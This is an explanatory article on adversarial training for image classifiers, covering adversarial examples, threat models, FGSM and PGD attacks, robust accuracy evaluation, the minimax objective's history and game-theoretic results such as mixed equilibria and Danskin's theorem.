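# Adversarial training in machine learning: the minimax objective, its history and its limits

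## Adversarial examples and the idea of training on them

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model give correct answers even when someone has altered its inputs to fool it. For each training input, the method searches for a small change that makes the model do badly, then trains the model on the changed input. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, where changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It has withstood testing better than most other defenses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested more than 50 defended classifiers from 35 papers and found that the most robust ones used variations on adversarial training.

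### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a sequence of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The model uses its weights, which are adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for each label from this input, and it outputs the most probable label. A modern network has millions of weights or more.

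A loss measures how bad that output was on a single example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that puts 90% on the right label has a loss of about 0.1; one that puts 1% on it has a loss of about 4.6. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

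Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the $i$-th training input and $y_i$ for its correct label. The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a small batch of examples. The developers then check the result on test examples not used in training.

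Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with a low average loss may still perform arbitrarily badly on any given input. Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, according to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

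Someone who searches deliberately for an adversarial example is much more likely to find one, because they can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the routine that training uses to adjust the weights and lower the loss, can also compute this gradient while the weights are held fixed. The gradient contains one slope per pixel value, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker uses these slopes to change the pixels in ways that raise the loss.

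Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled images:

- MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, with 60,000 examples for training.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships.
- ImageNet is a far larger collection of ordinary photographs, which classifiers usually sort into a thousand categories.

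### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong even though the correct answer has not changed. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They shifted its colour values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon. The two pictures look the same to a person.

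The stated limits matter, because an attacker without any could simply paste in a photograph of a gibbon. The perturbation set is the set of alterations the attacker may make to a given input. For images, researchers nearly always define it by a maximum size, written $\epsilon$. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, write it in essentially this form:

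$$\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and every value of } x+\delta \text{ lies in } [0,1]\}$$

The symbol $\delta$ is the alteration, one number for each pixel value, and the second condition only ensures that the result is still a valid image. The double bars denote a norm, a rule for measuring how large $\delta$ is. This literature mostly uses two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

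The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Papers that keep the 0 to 255 scale write the same limit as $\epsilon = 8$. The limit applies separately to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once.

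An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes to all colour values. At 0.5, a usual limit for CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes only one value can move it by half its full range, which the L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids. The L-infinity limit allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255, but that alteration has an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. So a defence against attacks within one limit does not automatically work against attacks within the other.

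Limits also differ between datasets. Croce and Hein's tests use 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST under the L-infinity norm. The MNIST limit can be much larger because a pixel there means little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digit after changes of that size. There is still a ceiling, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier could be expected to classify correctly.

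### The threat model

A threat model specifies the perturbation set, which is the set of changes the attacker may make to the input, along with what the attacker knows about the model, how often the attacker may query it and how much computation the attacker can use. Many papers also state the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. For a malware detector, perhaps the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless. Carlini and colleagues insist on a precise threat model even when the research isn't motivated by a real attacker, because without one a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false.

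A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, so it can compute input gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but the term covers different levels of access. Some black-box attackers see the model's probabilities and others only its final label, some may send a limited number of queries, and some have the training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes authors for using these terms for slightly different settings, and says that any serious threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

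The practice of assuming a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, comes partly from cryptography, where under Kerckhoffs' principle a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. It is also the stronger test, because a white-box attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge. A model that withstands every white-box attacker therefore withstands every black-box attacker with the same perturbation set, but one that withstands every black-box attacker may still be vulnerable to a white-box attacker. Black-box attackers still have options because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network will frequently fool another with a different architecture and different training data.

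### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The term $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function discards the size of each component and keeps only its direction, $+1$ or $-1$. The method therefore moves every pixel value by the full amount allowed, in whichever direction would increase the loss. An L-infinity limit applies to each value separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other allowed change would increase it more.

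Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny steps can have an effect by using a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Suppose the input has $n$ values and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$. If the attacker moves each value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every product increases and the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The limit $\epsilon$ does not depend on $n$, so the total effect grows in proportion to the number of input values.

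Suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01, the input is a CIFAR-10 image, and $\epsilon = 8/255$. Changing one value by $\epsilon$ moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 values by $\epsilon$, each in the worst direction, moves it by about 0.96. If the attacker instead chose each direction by coin toss, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by less than 0.02.

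Real networks show the same contrast between chosen and random changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Those changes came from a slower attack than FGSM, but FGSM does nearly as much harm to an undefended model when the perturbation limit is large. A single FGSM step at $\epsilon = 0.3$ reduced the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry's group from 99.2% to 6.4%.

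The linear explanation is exact for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, where FGSM finds the worst allowed input. It may not explain deep networks as well. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought deep networks were close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined are considerably less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is some evidence against the theory. Adding up small changes over many pixels is still a good intuition for why those changes can matter, but it doesn't show that one straight step finds the worst image in the perturbation set. Stronger attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) take several small steps, returning to the set after each.

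### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack has tried to alter each input within the perturbation set. Because robust accuracy is defined by the attack used, a figure reported without the attack means very little.

A model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its accuracy against the worst possible attacker. The model is robust on an image only if it classifies every allowed version of that image correctly, and there are far too many versions to check. An attack tries some of them. Finding an error proves that the model is not robust on that image, but the attack may also miss errors that exist. Uesato and colleagues stress that this differs from ordinary testing, where a held-out test set is as likely to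 overestimate the average loss as to underestimate it. An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it.

The measured accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues depends on the attack, even though all the attacks in the table have the same perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
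| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, images made on an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, images made on a copy trained without any defence | 86.0% |

The model is the same in every row, but someone who ran only the attack in the last row would conclude that it was almost immune. Croce and Hein found a much worse case, a defended CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 89.48% accuracy under one of their attacks and 0.00% under another.

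Running several different attacks, and counting an image as safe only if none of them succeeds, gives a tighter bound on a model's robustness but does not guarantee it. The standard test suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models.

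### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training loop. For each batch of training images, the algorithm holds the model's weights fixed and attacks the model on every image. It then computes the loss on the altered images with their original labels and adjusts the weights a little to lower it. It repeats the attack on the next batch, using the updated model.

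The attack must be rerun after every update, because each update changes which alterations do the most harm. Adversarial images prepared in advance would soon target weaknesses the model no longer has. The altered images keep their original labels, and nobody checks that the altered panda is still a panda. This is safe only if the perturbation set is small enough that no allowed change alters the right answer.

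Adding random noise to the training images takes less computation than generating adversarial examples, but it hardly helped when Goodfellow and his colleagues tried both on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions reduced the error to 17.9%. However, they used FGSM for both training and testing, so 17.9% is only a lower bound on the worst-case error at this $\epsilon$, and a better attack might well cause more.

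## The history of the minimax idea and the other methods called adversarial

Statisticians had a theory of choosing for the worst case decades before anyone trained a neural network on altered images. In 1939 Abraham Wald treated two standard tasks of statistics, testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities, as cases of a single problem, in which someone must turn data into a decision without knowing the true state of the world. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, a biographical article, his paper already contains definitions of loss, risk and the minimax decision rule. The loss is the cost of a decision in a given state. The risk $R(d,s)$ of a rule $d$ is its average loss over the data that state $s$ would produce. A minimax rule has the smallest possible maximum risk:

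$$\min_{d}\ \max_{s}\ R(d,s)$$

Suppose rule A has a risk of 1 in one state and 9 in another, while rule B has a risk of 4 in both. The minimax choice is B, even if the second state hardly ever occurs. Anyone who uses the minimax principle, including in adversarial training, accepts this kind of trade.

Wald returned to the idea in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). According to MacTutor, opinions differ on how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on the theory of games. Wald's approach resembles a game because it treats the unknown state as an opponent. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a website about Wald's model, describes that opponent as an antagonistic Nature who tries to maximise whatever the decision maker wants to minimise.

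### Robust optimisation and the support vector machine

Robust optimisation applies the same principle to planning problems. A planner who minimises cost using measured data may get a plan that works badly, or not at all, if one measurement is slightly off. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) describe the remedy in *Understanding Adversarial Training*. The planner defines an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might really have, and picks the plan with the lowest cost on the worst data in that set. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski wrote the textbook on the subject, *Robust Optimization* (2009). In adversarial training, the perturbation set is an uncertainty set around each training input.

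Before neural networks took over, researchers had already brought this to classifiers. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that one of the most popular classifiers had been solving a robust problem all along. A linear support vector machine labels an input $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w^\top x + b$. Its loss on an example, the hinge loss, is $\max(1 - y(w^\top x + b),\, 0)$, which is zero if the example lies well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily as the example moves the wrong way. Training also penalises large weights, a practice known as regularisation, and the usual justification is that the penalty prevents overfitting. Xu and his co-authors proved that the penalty has another meaning. For the L2 norm, their result is:

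$$\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 \le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w^\top (x_i - \delta_i) + b),\,0\big) \;=\; \min_{w,b}\ c\,\|w\|_2 + \sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b),\,0\big)$$

On the left, an attacker moves the training points to raise the loss. On the right, the penalty $c\|w\|_2$ replaces the attacker. Moving one point a distance $s$ raises its loss by at most $s\|w\|_2$, so moves totalling $c$ raise the loss by at most $c\|w\|_2$. The attacker can reach this maximum by taking a point already on the wrong side of the boundary and moving it the full distance $c$ in the worst direction, so the two sides are equal. The proof therefore requires that no straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, so that such a point always exists.

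The budget $c$ covers the whole training set. Adversarial training instead gives every example its own budget of $c$, so with $m$ examples the attacker's total budget grows to $mc$. Xu and colleagues considered this overly conservative. Their objection is fair if the disturbance is measurement noise, which is unlikely to hit every example in the worst way at once, but it is weaker if the attacker is a spammer who can rewrite every message.

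### Spam filters and evasion attacks

Much of the early work on attackers started with spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that a filter can deteriorate rapidly after deployment as spammers learn to defeat it, and that the only known solution was to keep rebuilding it by hand. They instead treated classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary. Their method computes the adversary's optimal strategy and produces the optimal classifier given that strategy. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the standard way. The method assumes that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, which real spammers rarely do.

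Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered a simpler attacker, one that can delete a fixed number of features from each input. For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find because it removes the features that contribute most to the correct answer. Training against deletions pushes a spam filter to spread its weight over many words, so it depends less on any one word that a spammer could stop using. This was already a worst-case objective with a separate perturbation set for each example, eight years before FGSM.

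Neither approach offered a general way to attack a nonlinear classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) provided one in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they reposted in 2017. Their attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they altered an MNIST digit that any person would read as a 3 until a support vector machine labelled it 7. The attack did poorly against neural networks until they added a "mimicry" term, which pulls the altered input towards known examples of the class the attacker wants to imitate. They proposed the attack as a way to assess classifiers and choose between them, and did not train on its results.

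*Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Fabio Roli's history of the field, distinguishes these evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained classifier, from poisoning attacks, which alter its training data. Adversarial training defends against evasion. Biggio and Roli also pointed out that the spam work predates the deep-learning papers that many researchers treat as the beginning of the field, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) acknowledges.

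### Training neural networks on their own failures

The deep-learning work on adversarial examples starts with Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2013. They chose a wrong label and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign that label. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried in every network they studied, and they altered a random sample of correctly classified ImageNet pictures so that they were all classified as ostriches.

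They also trained a small network on MNIST with a pool of adversarial examples mixed into the training data, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the same network with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The gain appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images. These errors were measured on clean images, so they give little evidence of whether the network was harder to attack. The method was also slow, since every new example needed its own L-BFGS search.

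Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle in 2014 with FGSM, which needs only one gradient per image. Training on FGSM examples cut the error on such examples to 17.9% and lowered the error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.782% error on clean images over five runs, about as good as the best published result on that version of MNIST.

Their analysis of logistic regression connects this to the support vector machine. When the attacker can change each input value by $\epsilon$, the worst-case loss on an example is

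$$\log\big(1 + \exp(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b))\big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker's contribution sits inside the loss, so it stops mattering once the model classifies the example with a wide enough margin. In Xu's equation the penalty sits outside and never goes away. Goodfellow's team found that the difference matters in practice. Adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.25$ worked well on MNIST, while an ordinary penalty on the first layer's absolute weights, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left a network stuck above 5% error on its own training data.

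The paper's results also hint at a problem. FGSM examples made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made on the trained network itself. An attacker with the weights should do at least as well as one without them. Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale.

### The min-max formulations of 2015

Goodfellow and his co-authors had already remarked that their procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error, or as learning to play a game against an adversary. Two groups made this the definition of the method in 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, objected that earlier training methods were heuristic, with no analysis to show that the resulting classifiers were robust. Shaham's group arrived at the same objective from robust optimisation. In the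 notation of the previous section it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{B}(x_i,\epsilon)}\ L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack step of the training loop, and the outer minimisation is the weight update that follows it. The loss no longer includes clean images, except when the attacker leaves an image unchanged, which is always allowed.

Neither group could solve the exact minimax problem. Shaham and colleagues call the exact inner search intractable in general and replace it with one gradient step, which doubles the training time. Under an L-infinity limit, that step is FGSM. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the best single step alters only the pixel with the largest gradient, and changing that one pixel was sometimes enough to fool their MNIST network. Huang's group also relied on a linear approximation,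 so their complaint about missing guarantees applied to their own networks too.

Shaham's team collected 1,203 altered MNIST digits, all of which an ordinary network misclassified. After retraining with an L-infinity limit, the network classified 80.0% of them correctly, compared with 33.8% after retraining with an L1 limit. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, which used 1,712 images, the network retrained with the L-infinity limit classified 65.0% correctly. These images are an easy test for the retrained networks because they were made to fool the original ones. The team also made new attacks on the retrained networks and found them more robust than the originals, but these attacks again used a single FGSM step.

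Huang's group compared their method with Goodfellow's. On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 1.5, a small convolutional network kept 50.1% accuracy under their strongest attack after ordinary training, 90.4% after Goodfellow's method and 96.3% after theirs. Training also used an L2 limit, which favours their method over one designed for L-infinity. On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller, with 75.0% accuracy for their method and 73.4% for Goodfellow's.

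More worryingly, a CIFAR-10 network trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network, scored 73.8% under the same attack even though its training included no adversarial examples. A network trained without either scored 41.0%. Batch normalisation isn't meant as a defence, so the most likely explanation is that the attack was too weak to find the errors.

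The two papers' results for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also differ. In Shaham's experiments, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.4%. In Huang and colleagues' experiments without batch normalisation, it fell from 88.1% to 86.4% when they added adversarial training to dropout.

### ImageNet and the weakness of one-step training

The earlier experiments had all used small images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it made models robust to single-step attacks. They also found that trained models did better on adversarial examples than on clean ones, an effect they named label leaking. This can't happen with a true worst-case attack, which could always leave the image unchanged. It happened because the single-step attack uses the correct label to compute its step, so the alteration carries information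 about the label that the model can learn to use. Kurakin's team recommended computing the step without the true label.

Other evidence also suggested that one step was a poor substitute for the worst case. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM caused errors on roughly 63% to 69% of images on ordinary ImageNet models, for perturbation limits between 2 and 32 on the 0 to 255 scale. Making the limit sixteen times as large barely raised the error rate, which suggests that FGSM failed to exploit most of the larger limit.

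The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a more serious problem. Models trained on FGSM examples resisted white-box attacks better than black-box ones, a pattern faintly visible in Goodfellow's MNIST figures. The reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Training can lower the loss on FGSM examples by making the model correct on them, or by distorting the loss surface near each image so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. In the second case, an attacker can get past the distortion by taking a small random step before following the gradient.

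Florian Tramèr and colleagues responded with *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which added adversarial examples made on other, already trained networks to the training data. The model can't weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradients, because the attacks don't use them. The method mainly helps against black-box attackers, who also make their examples on other networks. Stronger attacks of this kind later reduced the accuracy of Tramèr's models. Mądry and colleagues kept attacking the model being trained, but took many steps in the inner search instead of the single step used by earlier methods.

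The extra steps lengthen training time roughly in proportion to their number. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the first multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet, which ran on 53 machines.

### Other methods called adversarial

Several other methods have "adversarial" in their names and a different opponent. The generative adversarial network, or GAN, causes the most confusion, partly because Goodfellow was the first author of both the GAN paper and the FGSM paper in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into, say, a picture, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a picture came from the real data:

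$$\min_{G}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) is also a minimax problem, but the maximisation is over the weights of a second network, which keeps learning throughout training. Adversarial training instead runs a separate search for each input and discards the result after the update. GAN training also doesn't involve altering an input while keeping its correct answer the same. It is meant to produce convincing samples and doesn't make a classifier robust.

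Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and colleagues developed around 2015, helps a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. Suppose a developer has labelled catalogue photographs of products and unlabelled webcam pictures of similar products. One part of the network computes features from each picture, a second uses them to predict the product, and a third uses them to predict which collection the picture came from. Training favours features that help identify the product without revealing the collection, in the hope that the product predictor will then also work on the webcam pictures.

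Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses a discriminator to teach behaviour from demonstrations. The discriminator compares the learner's actions with an expert's, and the learner earns reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (Pinto et al., 2017) is much closer to adversarial training. One policy learns to control a simulated robot while an opponent policy learns to apply forces that make the robot fail. The opponent is a source of worst-case disturbances, but it has to learn how to cause them, so the protection depends on how well the opponent has learned.

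In red teaming, people or AI models search for a system's failures by trying to make it misbehave, for example by writing prompts that get harmful instructions out of a chatbot. The search itself doesn't change the system. If the developers then train the system on these failures and repeat the search, they are doing a slow form of adversarial training.

| Method | Opponent | What the opponent controls | Is the opponent learned? | What fixes the right answer | Success |
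|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | A search against the current model | A limited change to each training input | Usually not | The original label | Correct answers on the worst allowed inputs |
| GAN | Discriminator | The signal that trains the generator | Yes | Whether a sample is real or generated | Samples that pass as real |
| Domain-adversarial training | Domain classifier | The pressure to remove signs of origin from the features | Yes | Task labels from the first collection | Accuracy on the second collection |
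| Adversarial imitation learning | Discriminator | The learner's reward | Yes | The expert's demonstrations | Behaviour that passes as the expert's |
| Robust adversarial reinforcement learning | A second policy | Forces on the simulated robot | Yes | The task's reward | High reward despite disturbances |
| Red teaming | People or AI models | Prompts and other inputs | Sometimes | Written rules or human judgement | Finding failures before others do |

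Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2015, belongs with the first row despite its separate name. It also searches for a small, damaging change to each input, but it measures damage by how far the change moves the model's prediction. It therefore works on unlabelled data, but it treats the model's prediction on the clean input as correct.

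## The minimax objective and the conditions of its guarantee

The min-max objective of 2015 adds up worst-case losses over a fixed list of training examples. Developers care more about the inputs a model will receive later, so Mądry and colleagues state the goal as an average over the whole distribution those inputs come from:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

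Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The inner maximisation finds the worst loss for each input, and the average of these losses is the adversarial risk $\rho(\theta)$. The outer minimisation looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this risk lowest. Averaging over all future inputs is impossible, so training uses the average over the training examples.

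The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate alteration for each input after seeing both the input and the weights. If the maximum were outside, the attacker would need a single alteration that worked on all inputs, which is much harder to find. The objective takes the worst case over alterations but only the average over inputs, so a model with a low adversarial risk may still be easy to fool on one input in a thousand.

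### A linear example

For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has a simple exact solution. A classifier with weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and no bias predicts $+1$ if its score, $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The input $x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4)$ has the label $+1$, and its score is $0.6 - 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6$. For an input labelled $+1$, the score is also the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right.

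An attacker with an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ reduces the margin most by lowering the first value, raising the second and lowering the third, each by the full $\epsilon$. The margin falls by $2\epsilon + \epsilon + 0.5\epsilon = 3.5\epsilon$, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights. No allowed attack can therefore change the answer if $\epsilon$ is below $0.6/3.5$, or about 0.171. The loss in the table is the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, which is cross-entropy for a two-label linear classifier.

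| Limit $\epsilon$ | Worst allowed input | Margin | Logistic loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.437 | Right |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.576 | Right |
| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | −0.10 | 0.744 | Wrong |

A margin of zero gives a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. With two labels, the answer is right if the loss is below that value and wrong if it is above.

### The order of moves

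In the objective, the defender chooses the weights first and the attacker responds. This order matches a white-box attack, in which the attacker studies the finished model. It also makes the game harder for the defender.

Suppose the defender has only two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker has only two alterations, $a$ and $b$. Alteration $a$ fools A but not B, and $b$ fools B but not A. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the matching alteration and the error is 1. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender picks the other classifier and the error is 0. In any such game, the side that moves second does at least as well as it would by moving first:

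$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ L \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta}\ L$$

A developer who attacks a model once, retrains it fully on the altered images and then stops has measured the quantity on the left, but white-box attackers will inflict the one on the right. Repeating the procedure may not help. In the two-classifier game, the defender would keep switching between A and B, and the attacker between $a$ and $b$, without ever settling. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such alternating best responses may fail to converge even for a linear classifier. Their game has a single stable pair of strategies, and the classifier in that pair is provably robust, so the procedure can fail even when a robust classifier exists.

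A defender can improve on an error of 1 by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. If the attacker knows the odds but not the result of the toss, either alteration succeeds with probability 1/2. The attacker can also hold the error at 1/2 by choosing between $a$ and $b$ at random. Neither side then gains by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. It is a mixed equilibrium because both sides randomise. The game has no pure equilibrium, which is one without randomness.

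*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that a version of the classification game has no pure equilibrium either, and concludes that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. The paper also gives a toy example in which a random mixture of classifiers does better than adversarial training. However, a second classifier adds its own weaknesses, so more attacks sometimes work, and the mixture helps only if the most damaging attacks are unlikely enough to succeed.

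Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with points on a line. Half of the points lie at 0 and have a negative label. The other half have a positive label and are split equally between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels points positive only to the left of $-1/2$, and the other only to the right of $1/2$. Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the points without an attacker and on all of them with one.

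Choosing between the two classifiers by coin toss lowers the error under attack to 3/4. The attacker still fools both classifiers on every positive point by moving it to 0, but can move a point that starts at 0 only left or right, and either move fools just one classifier. If the attacker always moved these points to the right, the defender could cut the error to 1/2 by always using the left-hand classifier. So the attacker should toss a coin too, which brings the error back to 3/4.

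Meunier's group proved that, for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest risk a randomising defender can secure by moving first equals the highest risk a randomising attacker can secure by moving first, so the order of moves doesn't matter. Without randomisation, the usual way to get such a result is to assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights and concave (dome-shaped) in the alteration. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) prove that their training method converges under assumptions of this kind, but say that deep networks clearly don't satisfy them.

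Randomisation has brought only a small practical gain so far. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks and beat ordinary adversarial training by slightly more than one percentage point of robust accuracy, without losing clean accuracy. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks about twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each setup and say that the amount of computation required makes precise conclusions difficult.

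The benefit of randomisation also depends on the threat model. If an altered input has an independent 50% chance of fooling the defence each time it is submitted, an attacker who can keep resubmitting it and needs only one success will succeed within ten tries 99.9% of the time. Randomisation is more useful where a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as a blocked account.

### Danskin's theorem

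To train a single deterministic network, the developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. This is awkward because the worst alteration itself depends on the weights. In the 1960s, John Danskin proved a theorem that removes most of the difficulty. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss on one example and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta} g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and that this gradient varies continuously with both. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the weights move in a direction $h$ is

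$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ contains all the alterations that tie for worst. If only one alteration $\delta^*$ is worst, $\phi$ has an ordinary gradient, equal to $\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$. A small change in the weights does shift the worst alteration slightly, but $\delta^*$ was already at the maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

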